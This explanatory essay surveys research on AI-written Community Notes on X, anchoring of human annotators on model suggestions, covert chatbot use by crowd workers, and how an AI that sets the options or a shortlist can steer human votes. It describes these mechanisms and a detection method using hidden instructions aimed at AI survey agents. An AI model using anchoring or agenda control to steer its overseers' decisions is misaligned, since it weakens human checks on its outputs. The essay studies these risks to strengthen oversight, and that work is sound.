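From June 2 to June 29, 2026, the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of Helpful ones, but received only 22 per cent of the ratings. Its share of ratings was low partly because some of its notes were deleted early and stopped collecting them. Its Helpful notes received 55 per cent of all views of Helpful notes. Of the ratings on its notes, 29 per cent went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17 per cent for notes by X's top writers.

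The fact that AI writes half of the Helpful notes would mean little if people would have written the same ones anyway. Among posts that received a Helpful note, 42 per cent had only AI proposals, 30 per cent had only human proposals, and 28 per cent had both. Miller and colleagues take the 42 per cent to mean that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. But some of those posts may never have received a human note, in which case the AI added a correction that readers would otherwise have missed. The figures can't show how many posts fall into each case.

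Other numbers suggest that much of the AI's output adds to what people write rather than replacing it. The daily number of Helpful notes, from people and AI combined, grew by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026, though other changes to the programme may have contributed. People also kept writing, at least at first. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of the programme's public data by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, while AI output rose from 93 notes in the first month to 8,109 in February.

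### Why two studies reached opposite results

The R Street study covered 423,915 notes, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. X displayed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human ones. It displayed a higher share of AI notes in every main topic, including politics, where it displayed 15.8 per cent of AI notes and 5.7 per cent of human notes. Among notes that were finally rated helpful or unhelpful, 88.8 per cent of AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 68.5 per cent of human notes.

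Li and Bakker (2026) found the reverse in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They built an AI writer that wrote 1,614 notes on X from November 2025 to January 2026, and compared these with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. X displayed 13.07 per cent of the AI notes and 18.02 per cent of the human ones.

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. People can write a note on any post, including those that few others will see or that need no correction. AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, drawn from feeds that X builds from users' requests and doubts. On the posts that Li and Bakker's program chose, human notes did about twice as well as human notes in general, and matched the 18.0 per cent that R Street found for AI. R Street's comparison therefore reflects both skill at writing notes and the advantage of starting with posts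 better suited to them.

R Street's figure for notes with a verdict doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves out notes that too few people rated and notes that raters disagreed on, both of which are common. It can also overstate a writer's performance if the writer withdraws weak notes before they receive a negative verdict, as the Community Writer was doing by June 2026.

Comparing AI and human notes on the same posts controls for differences between posts, but not for differences in exposure. During Li and Bakker's trial, an AI writer received a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. Where a post had both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22. The bridging algorithm pulls scores towards zero when ratings are few, so the AI notes would have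 been at a disadvantage even if people liked them equally well. Li and Bakker found no evidence that AI notes received fewer ratings when both kinds appeared at about the same time.

To get around this, the researchers first looked at 108,169 individual ratings, which don't depend on how many other people voted. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters each scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The AI notes were better liked overall, but a note on a partisan subject would also need agreement from right-leaning raters, who scored the AI notes only about 0.01 higher.

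Li and Bakker also rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a given post. AI notes scored slightly higher on average, at 0.21 against 0.18 for human notes, and the difference was statistically significant. On these scores, 2.40 per cent of AI notes and 1.89 per cent of human notes would have become Helpful, but that gap could easily be chance. Both shares were low because the method discarded most of the ratings. The trial gives good evidence that people rated this program's notes more favourably, but much weaker evidence that more of them would have reached the public with equal exposure to raters.

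The timing now favours the AI. In June 2026, the Community Writer had the first surviving note on 60 per cent of the posts where another writer also proposed one. This early start helps the AI collect ratings, as it helped people during Li and Bakker's trial.

Raters' complaints suggest that AI writers are worse than human writers at judging when a post needs a note. R Street found that "note not needed" accounted for 50.6 per cent of unhelpful ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4 per cent on human ones. One AI note, for example, correctly explained the origin of a meme character on a post that was only a joke. Raters were less likely to fault AI notes than human ones for bias or speculation. None of these studies directly tested whether the notes were accurate.

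### What the raters control

X says people still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues, several of whom run Community Notes, call human contributors its "core and ultimate authority". X also says on its help page that notes don't represent the company's viewpoint and that its staff can't edit them.

However, a few accounts now write most of the notes that people approve. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind the AI writers as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. That fits the June figures, in which X's Community Writer alone wrote more than half of the Helpful notes.

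Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on display shows that people value them. This fairly answers the claim that X forced the notes on its users, since people with differing views had to rate each one helpful. But the number on display also depends on how many notes the AI submits. If the Community Writer stopped, or if a change to Grok gave its notes a consistent slant, it would affect about half of the notes the public sees. R Street raised the same concern about a few large operators, but noted that requiring agreement across camps gives some protection.

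The concern is greater because X runs the Community Writer and also wrote the rules that it and its competitors follow. The company designs the feeds, the admission test, the quota formula and the algorithm that scores the notes. Outside developers can object to any of these and inspect much of the code, but they can't change them.

People still matter as writers too, particularly when news is moving fast. DiResta found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so an AI writer often can't read an election official's public explanation until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it somewhere the AI can reach. A person can open the page and write the note. This may be one reason so many posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal.

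Neither AI nor human writers can do much about raters who refuse to agree. R Street describes a filter that blocks notes when their early ratings show a sharp political split. A note with dozens of ratings and majority support may still carry the label "needs more ratings", as does a note that hardly anyone has seen, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether a note lacks agreement or attention. More raters would help a note that lacks agreement only if they included people from the other camp who were willing to approve it. According to the Community Notes guide, X uses the tab of notes awaiting ratings to try to bring in raters with diverse perspectives.

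Professional fact-checkers have noticed the same problem. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them, who stressed that the consensus rule often delays or blocks notes on polarizing topics. They found AI useful for speed and drafting, but many wanted a person to check its notes before publication. Some worried that a system developed in one part of the world would misread claims from another. Fact-checkers have a stake in this, since Meta replaced their services in the United States with community notes, but their complaint about polarizing topics is consistent with what happened in Los Angeles.

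R Street's figures on politics offer some hope that AI could write notes both camps accept, though AI's lead there may also be partly due to the choice of posts. Accurate notes on the Pratt rumour ended in deadlock whether AI programs or people wrote them.

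## What happens to human labels when people see the model's answer first?

In data labelling, people often see a model's proposed label beside a sentence, picture or table before they record their own. Seeing the suggestion first can pull their labels towards the model's answer, an effect called anchoring, even though the model has no vote. X doesn't show people who rate a Community Note a model's verdict on it, though a model may have drafted the note.

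### How a crowd produces a label

AI developers and social scientists need large sets of labelled examples to train and test models. Experts are slow and expensive, so many projects pay people on platforms such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label items by following written instructions. These workers are called annotators.

Usually several annotators label each item separately, and the majority's answer becomes the "ground truth", which later work treats as correct. If three out of five say that a comment is abusive, it enters the data as abusive. The method works because people tend to make different mistakes, so any one mistake rarely wins a majority. Snow and colleagues showed in 2008 that the combined judgements of non-experts could match expert quality on a range of language tasks, and the practice spread quickly, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath,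 Falk and colleagues, 2026).

Projects also measure how far the annotators agree. A common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random labelling would produce. Researchers often take a high alpha as a sign that the labels are reliable, but this makes sense only if the annotators reached their answers independently.

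Many projects now have a model label the items first and ask people to correct its work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls this pre-annotation. It can cut weeks of work to days, and the corrected labels can be more accurate than the model's own. But studies that report high-quality labels from this method often measure quality by agreement between annotators, which may be high only because everyone saw the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, which found that errors made with pre-annotation follow more of a pattern than those of unaided annotators.

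### The same quotes with and without GPT-4's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much seeing a model's suggestion changes the labels people choose. The study used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and 200 from conversations in Boston about problems in marginalised communities. For the New York quotes, annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives influenced a health decision. They could give a quote several labels or none.

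The study's 410 Prolific workers made more than 7,000 annotations. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. On the New York quotes, some annotators worked without suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: as a line of text under the quote, as the same line with a note that the labels came from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and again with GPT-4 on the Boston quotes.

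To measure the effect, they calculated the share of the model's suggested labels that the crowd also gave. If GPT-4 suggests five labels for a quote and the majority picks two of them, the overlap is 40 per cent. These are the averages for the New York quotes:

| Annotators who had to agree | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
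| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The overlap between people's labels and the model's suggestions roughly doubled under the usual majority rule, however the suggestions were shown. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not make them noticeably more cautious. Highlighting the suggested labels on the form produced the highest share of unanimous votes, 38 per cent. Llama's suggestions also influenced people, with 65 per cent overlap under the majority rule.

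The suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though they may have spent some of the extra time on a question that asked them to rate the suggestions. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and reported understanding the task better. About 12 per cent of answers to the basic comprehension questions were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, so the suggestions don't seem to have stopped people from reading.

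### How the model's score rose

Researchers often test a model by comparing its labels with those of a crowd. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose eight quotes deserve a certain label, and a model gives it to 24 quotes, including all eight. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.33, and its F1 score is 0.50. Now suppose annotators see those 24 labels and accept 12 of the 16 wrong ones. The "truth" grows to 20 quotes, all of which the model labelled. The model's precision rises to 0.83 and its F1 score to 0.91, although its answers haven't changed.

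Schroeder and colleagues found the same effect. GPT-4's average F1 score was .47 against the labels of the unassisted crowd and .79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from .44 to .79 in the same comparison. GPT-4's score rose from .20 to .76 for the label "Health Education & Support" but stayed at .81 for "Discussion of post-pandemic future".

Nobody should test a model on labels it helped to write, as the researchers say. But a project can easily do this by having people approve a model's output and then reporting how often they approved it. Taking the suggestions from a different model may not fix this. Llama scored .62 against GPT-4's labels, well above its score against the unassisted crowd, so labels from a crowd that has moved towards GPT-4 may also make Llama look better than it is.

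Suggestions can change a study's findings as well as a model's score. Without them, the majority found only 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccination decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, the majority found 19. This moved data from a distant last among the three personal motives on the list to a tie for second with the wish to get back to normal. A health department that read only the assisted labels might wrongly conclude that more statistics would persuade many people.

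### Why a majority of five doesn't remove the error

In one quote, someone praises a local organisation for its children's activities and says people can get jobs there. The suggested label was "Employers", which under the instructions applies only when a person's workplace affected their health decisions. The quote doesn't mention a health decision, but the reference to jobs makes the label look plausible.

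If five people label this quote unaided, the mistake becomes the majority label only if at least three of them make it independently. But if they all see the model's suggestion first, a single model error reaches all five, and they may all accept it for the same reason.

Agreement statistics can make this problem worse by making the labels look more reliable. When people accept the same suggestions from the model, alpha rises even though nobody has added any evidence about the quotes. Part of the apparent agreement between five people is the model's single answer, counted several times.

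### Were the suggestions wrong?

The experiment shows that people's labels moved towards the model's suggestions, but it can't show how often this made the labels worse, because no panel of experts had settled the right answers and unaided annotators in a trial run had only low to medium agreement on these quotes. Some suggestions may have drawn attention to labels that people had missed.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such help from the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators had tagged short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet, and experts later relabelled a sample that contained many disputed cases. For most tags, the annotators were right more than 90 per cent of the time when they applied the tag, but they had often missed about half the sentences that should have had it. A model caught some of these, including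 the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which implies that the speaker is a vegetarian.

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they knew the right answers. People caught 82 per cent of wrong digits and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors when spotting them required understanding the labelling rules. A majority vote of five people would usually miss such an error.

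This experiment had no group without suggestions, so some people may have missed the harder errors because they found the rules difficult, rather than because of anchoring. Still, the usual remedies may not help much. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators nor starting the task with three wrong suggestions, which might have put people on their guard, had a clear effect. When annotators had to supply the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer. People who distrusted AI rejected more correct suggestions, but they were more accurate overall because they let fewer errors through.

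Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts, who might resist a model's suggestions better than crowd workers. Evidence from medicine suggests that experts are still influenced. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to make an estimate alone and then another with an AI's advice. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure. For example, an expert who first estimated 40 per cent would typically end up near 50 after seeing advice of 60.

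Moving halfway towards advice is sensible if it is about as good as one's own judgement, but the experts moved towards it whether it would improve their estimate or make it worse. The advice seemed to influence them more under time pressure. The study didn't compare them with non-experts on the same task, so experts may still resist advice more than a crowd would.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

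Duolingo's annotators see the model's answer only after they have recorded their own. Gao and colleagues adopted this order to limit anchoring, and cite the Schroeder study among their reasons. They did not compare it with showing the model's answer first, so their work does not show whether it limits anchoring.

Outside labelling, *First Impressions* (2026) varied the order in which people saw an AI summary and a set of user reviews before giving their own ratings. The summary moved their ratings more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either position.

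*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the remedy more directly, with student teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and the other half contained a plausible error. One group answered before seeing the recommendation and could then revise, while another saw it from the start.

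| | Judged first | Saw the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the advice was good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first made people much less likely to copy bad advice. The small loss when the advice was good could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a larger one. Half of the advice was misleading by design, which made protection against it unusually valuable. The benefit would be smaller with a model that is nearly always right.

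In one experiment from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 Prolific workers judged whether pairs of photos showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one condition, they saw the AI's answer with the photos. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. Workers were more accurate in both conditions than without advice, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

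People accepted wrong advice from the AI in 2.1 per cent of all decisions when they saw it immediately, and in 0.9 per cent when they answered first. But in another 1.9 per cent of decisions, people who answered first had already made the same mistake as the AI. Because the answers matched, the system showed them nothing, and they had no reason to look again. So when the AI was wrong, people who answered first did worse overall than those who saw its answer from the start. A labelling project that rechecks only disagreements would miss the same kind of error.

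The project could also keep the human and AI answers separate until the end. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI decide independently, and a tiebreaker settles any disagreement. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, except where people's own accuracy was no better than a coin flip. People given advice could not tell good advice from bad well enough, and overall they used it too little. In the Schroeder study, by contrast, people readily took suggestions. Reliance on advice probably depends on the task, and people may resist it more when they already have an answer of their own.

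A model may also lean towards a person's answer if it sees that answer first. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis in which an AI received the clinician's first assessment along with the case, with instructions to analyse the case independently before considering that assessment. Its analysis still appeared to lean towards the clinician's answer. To get two independent judgements, a project should therefore keep the person's answer out of the model's input, since telling the model to analyse the case independently first may not be enough.

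None of these experiments tested the kind of labelling in the Schroeder study, but judging first still gives such a project a set of labels made before anyone saw the model's answers, which it can use to score the model fairly. The drawback is that people must do the whole task themselves, losing any time pre-annotation would save, although Schroeder and colleagues found no such saving.

### When annotators ask a model themselves

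Hiding the model's answer doesn't help if annotators get one from a chatbot in another window. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 people, including 100 researchers who had paid crowds for written answers. Of those 100, 44 said they had seen signs of AI use in their data. Most of the 44 removed the suspect answers, but six kept some without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

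How often survey participants use AI depends heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded when participants copied its questions or pasted in text from elsewhere. These records and participants' own admissions suggested that 8 per cent of those on Prolific had used AI, compared with 84 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

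*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested for AI agents that complete whole surveys. The tests included checks on typing patterns and hidden instructions that only a machine would read. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on a service that recruits through Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 per cent of people who took the survey in person. These tests may miss people who ask a chatbot about a few questions and type the answers themselves, so the lower figure for Mechanical Turk doesn't mean that AI use there has fallen. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

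Looser tests give higher estimates. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 per cent of Prolific participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some may have been looking up a word or moving their own text, so this is an upper limit on LLM use.

AI use makes the answers more alike. Xu and Malkin found that the suspected AI answers covered more themes than the others but were closer to one another in meaning. Their priorities also differed: 11 per cent included a request for drone operators to delete their data, compared with 30 per cent of the other answers. If several annotators on the same item consult similar models, the majority may again be repeating one model's answer, this time without the people running the project knowing.

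Banning AI tools has had mixed results. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin simply asked 50 people not to use AI, and detected no use of it. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27 per cent of participants may still have used AI, and 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Most of these methods rely on written answers, but annotators often only tick a box. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a method for multiple-choice tasks based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much two sets of answers have in common beyond what a third set explains. If two annotators agree only where a model would have given the same answer, their agreement is weak evidence that either of them read the item. But an honest annotator who often agrees with the model could be hard to distinguish from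 one who copies it.

Hidden AI use could also have affected the Schroeder study, whose "unassisted" annotators worked online. It probably wasn't widespread, because GPT-4's labels agreed much less with theirs than with Llama's. If some of those annotators did consult a model, their labels were probably closer to GPT-4's than they would have been without it, so the study would understate how much its suggestions changed people's labels.

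## Can the AI control the result without having a vote?

A model can change how people vote by showing them its labels first. It can also change the result without affecting anyone's judgement, by deciding which options people vote on. Political economists call this agenda control, and they worked out much of its logic decades ago by studying officials who put budgets to voters.

### Why a bad default helps the proposer

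*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a body, such as a school board, that proposes a budget. Voters can only accept or refuse it. If they refuse, the law sets a default, such as last year's budget or no budget. Nobody else can propose a budget, so voters can't hold out for a better offer.

Suppose the possible outcomes lie on a line from 0 to 10, and each voter prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. The median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on either side, wants 5, and the proposer wants 9. If rejecting the proposal leaves the outcome at 3, the median voter will accept anything up to 7, since 7 is no further from 5 than 3 is. Everyone who wants more than 5 will also accept 7, so the proposer can offer 7 and win a majority. If rejecting the proposal leaves the outcome at 1, the median voter will accept anything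 up to 9, so the proposer can offer 9 and win.

The voters want the same things in both cases, and only their votes formally count. The outcome moves from 7 to 9 only because refusing the proposal would now leave them with a worse default. If the default were 5, the proposer would gain nothing, because a majority would refuse anything higher.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a price that every voter would like to reduce.

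They also suggested a test of the model. School boards in Oregon needed voters' approval for any budget above a limit based on the district's spending in 1916, raised by 6 per cent a year. In many districts that limit was zero. The model predicts that, other things being equal, these districts would spend more than those with a high limit, because their voters had more to lose by refusing.

On X, if raters don't approve a note, a misleading post appears without one. Raters who would prefer a neutral correction may still approve a slanted one if the alternative is to leave a harmful claim unanswered. They may accept more slant when the claim is more harmful.

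### What happens with rivals or more rounds

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, later wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The model assumes one proposer who makes one offer and knows exactly what voters will accept. A proposer who has to guess may ask for too much and end up with the default. An AI trained on millions of past votes may fit the theory better in this respect than a school board does.

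Rival proposals can remove the proposer's advantage. If the proposer offers 7, someone else can offer 6, which the median voter prefers, and a third person can offer 5.5. If anyone can make a proposal, the outcome should move to 5. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether limited competition would have the same effect.

*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) shows that the AI may not control the result. In the paper's procedure, each member of a group chooses to propose or to vote. With an odd number of members, one stable result is that only the median member proposes, and the group adopts that member's ideal. But suppose four members want −4, −3, 3 and 4, and those at −4 and 4 propose. The other two split their votes, and a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. The member at −4 could win outright only by proposing something above 2, which would gain the vote of the member at 3, but prefers the coin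 toss. Two competing AI systems could likewise leave voters with a choice between extremes if neither proposed anything moderate.

Giving the same proposer more rounds can make its control stronger. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies and three voters, who rank them as follows:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
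|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z, and all three voters prefer it to w. Yet with three rounds, the proposer gets w by proposing y, then x, then w. At the first vote, the voters know that accepting y will eventually lead to w and that refusing it will lead to x. Two of the three prefer w to x, so y passes.

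The trick depends on majority preferences that form a cycle, so that no policy beats all the others. Such cycles are typical when an issue has three or more dimensions, but not when the options lie on a single line. The trick also needs a known final round. Earlier work found that a proposer has much less power when bargaining can go on indefinitely.

### When the proposer is a language model

These theories assume that the proposer uses its position well. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested whether a language model does. Three copies of one model each represented a group and were told to get the most points for it. One copy chose the only offer, and then all three voted.

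In one game, a failed vote would leave the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second group vetoed, so everyone got the default scores. Even a selfish proposer could have done better with another plan, which would have given it 57 points and left both other groups better off too.

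In 60 games that required unanimity, only 6 ended in a deal that helped everyone. When the proposer could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. Two of the four plans in each game helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have put one of them to the vote about as often.

The voters made no such mistakes. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed the other 83. The experiment shows that voters can judge every offer correctly and still miss a deal that all of them would have approved. All the players were models, so it can't show how people would respond to such a proposer.

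An earlier experiment with a different model, GPT-4.1, compared voting rules. Majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, each at one group's expense. Unanimity passed only two, both of which helped everyone. Unanimity protected the minority but couldn't add better options to the ballot.

### How much a shortlist decides

AI ranking produces a shortlist more often than a single offer. Suppose an AI shortlists 10 of 100 items, and people pick their favourite from those 10. The AI and the people each score every item, and the two sets of scores are unrelated. Both sets follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

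If people could choose from all 100 items, their favourite would score 2.51 on average. But they choose only from the AI's top ten, which by their own standards are no better than a random ten, so their favourite of those averages only 1.54. There is a 90 per cent chance that the AI's ten leave out their favourite of the 100. Whichever item they choose comes from the AI's top ten, so it averages 1.73 on the AI's scale.

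| Who chooses | People's score for the winner | AI's score for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| People, from all 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| People, from the AI's top 30 | 2.04 | 1.15 |
| People, from the AI's top 10 | 1.54 | 1.73 |
| The AI alone | 0 | 2.51 |

With a shortlist of ten, the winner therefore ranks higher by the AI's standards than by the people's, although only people voted. With a shortlist of 12, the winner would rank about equally high by both.

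The loss shrinks as the two sets of scores become more alike. If ρ is the correlation between them, the winner's average score on the people's scale is roughly:

1.73ρ + 1.54 √(1 − 0.83ρ²)

The first term is the head start the shortlisted items get because the AI's scores partly match the people's. The second is what people gain by choosing among the ten. This gain falls as the AI's filter leaves items of more similar quality. The formula works well for correlations up to about 0.7.

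| Correlation between the scores | People's average score for the winner |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.5 |

Even a modest correlation between the AI's preferences and people's helps a lot. At 0.3, people recover almost half of what they lose to the filter, and at 0.5 they recover nearly three quarters. But if the AI tends to prefer what people dislike, they do much worse than with a random ten.

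A high correlation doesn't rule out bias. A model's scores could match people's ratings on most items but always be low for one kind, such as notes that cite foreign-language sources. People would be happy with most of their shortlists and never see the missing notes.

### A hiring process with three possible designs

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) examined a municipality that was considering an AI tool to interview job applicants by chat, score their answers and rank them. In the municipality's existing process for senior posts, a recruiter and the hiring manager each scored the CVs and then met to choose whom to shortlist. Personality tests, interviews and reference checks followed, and the hiring manager made the final choice.

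The analysis compared three ways to add the tool:

| Design | What the AI does | Who can still choose a low-ranked applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Removes applicants who lack a mandatory requirement | The recruiter and manager, who score everyone else |
| Scoring | Replaces the first human scores with its own | The selection meeting |
| Cut-off | Sends only its top-ranked applicants to tests and interviews | Nobody |

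The software is the same in all three designs, so testing the model alone can't show how much it affects the outcome. In the cut-off design, the hiring manager makes a real choice, but only among people the AI ranked highly. The other applicants are excluded, "unseen by any human assessor", as Brännström and colleagues put it. The exception is that the vendor's human evaluators score some applicants' answers when the AI doesn't. At the time, the tool didn't show the municipality which applicants had been scored by humans.

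In the scoring design, people can still pick anyone. But they haven't formed their own opinions from the CVs, and they would have to read the detailed score sheets to depart from the AI's ranking. The researchers expect this to make people accept the ranking, but did not test it.

People do have some control earlier on. The municipality and the vendor together write the interview template, which sets the questions and how much each counts. The municipality can therefore influence the criteria, but it can't correct the model's mistakes in applying them to applicants nobody sees.

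The study analysed the structure of the process before the municipality had used the tool, so it has no data on whom the AI would exclude or whether hiring would get worse. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the original assessment. The human process was flawed too, since the selection meeting kept no formal record of its reasons. After the assessment, the municipality began to log informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which applicants people had scored. Neither change would let anyone reconsider an applicant below the cut-off.

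### How voters can limit this control

Voters can add their own options, as X's users do when they write notes. This ends the proposer's monopoly, but only if someone notices what is missing and has time to add it.

It may be easier to check a sample of what the AI discarded. Suppose people see the AI's top ten along with ten random items from the other 90. If the AI's scores are unrelated to people's, the winner averages 1.87 on the people's scale and 0.77 on the AI's. If the AI had chosen all 20, the winner would have averaged the same on the people's scale but 1.39 on the AI's. The random items help people less when the AI's scores closely match their own, because they would reject most of those items anyway.

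People can also refuse the whole list, but how much that helps depends on what happens if they do. A manager who can reopen the search is in a stronger position than one who must leave the job empty.

Refusal also works badly when voters can't evaluate what they are offered. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately knows which options are available and puts one forward. In its main example, 86 per cent of possible options would benefit both sides. The proposer has eight to choose from, and the voter has a one in four chance of knowing whether the offer is good.

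The proposer then makes an offer that helps both sides 84 per cent of the time. But a voter who can't evaluate the offer accepts only 17 per cent of the time, because always accepting would tempt the proposer to make more selfish offers. Overall, two thirds of offers fail. Both sides would gain if the voter could evaluate offers somewhat more often, so even a selfish proposer has a reason to make its options easier to inspect.

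A short list can make the distrust worse. The proposer can include one good option for voters who can recognise it and fill the other places with options that serve its own interests. In the same example, when there are many options, a voter who can't tell them apart will refuse any list that contains less than about 37 per cent of them. A list of ten out of 100 is far below that level. But this result assumes the proposer adapts its choices to what voters will accept. An AI that ranks items by a fixed score might not do so, even if the score is biased.

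The shortlist calculation probably also overstates what people lose, because it assumes they could judge all 100 items without error. If they have time to judge only ten, ten random items would give them the same 1.54 as ten chosen by an AI whose scores are unrelated to theirs. If the AI's scores correlated with theirs at 0.5, its shortlist would raise that to 2.2. A filter that predicts their wishes even moderately well can therefore be a clear improvement for busy people, although it still shifts the result towards items the AI scores highly.

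A filter can help even when it ranks options differently from the user. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, imagine a driver, Alice, with three possible routes. On her own she picks the best one 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise mistakes the second-best for it. A map app shows her only the best and the worst. The app's ranking differs from hers, but she now always picks the best route because the app has removed the second-best. An app that shared her ranking would have shown her the top two, and she would have kept confusing them.

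This benefit depends on people judging the shortlist for themselves. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) proves that a person and an algorithm of equal accuracy do better together than the person alone if the algorithm shows its top two items and the person judges them independently. If the person anchors on the algorithm's order, the results are much worse. Shuffling the shortlist would hide that order and stop position bias from favouring the AI's top choice.

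One filter often has to serve many people with different tastes. Song and colleagues show that the filter with the highest average benefit always produces the same list. But in some cases, only a filter with some randomness leaves every type of user better off than they would be choosing alone.

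## When do human votes correct a model's errors?

Even when the right items reach voters, they may leave the AI's mistakes in place. Votes reliably correct a model's errors only if people see the cases it gets wrong, judge them without leaning on its answer, are usually right where it is wrong, and can overturn its answer by voting. A worked example shows how much each of these four conditions matters, but it first requires a rule for combining the votes of people with unequal skill.

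### How much weight should each voter get?

Suppose a committee has to answer a yes/no question, and some members are right more often than others. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the best voting rule in 1982. If members make their mistakes independently, a member who is right with probability p should have this weight:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction is the member's odds of being right. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and a person who is right 75 per cent of the time has odds of 3 to 1. When several independent voters agree, multiplying their odds gives the strength of their combined evidence. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition, so the committee can add the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total. The AI's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and each person's is ln 3, or 1.10, so the AI gets twice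 the weight of a person. Someone who is right only half the time gets zero weight.

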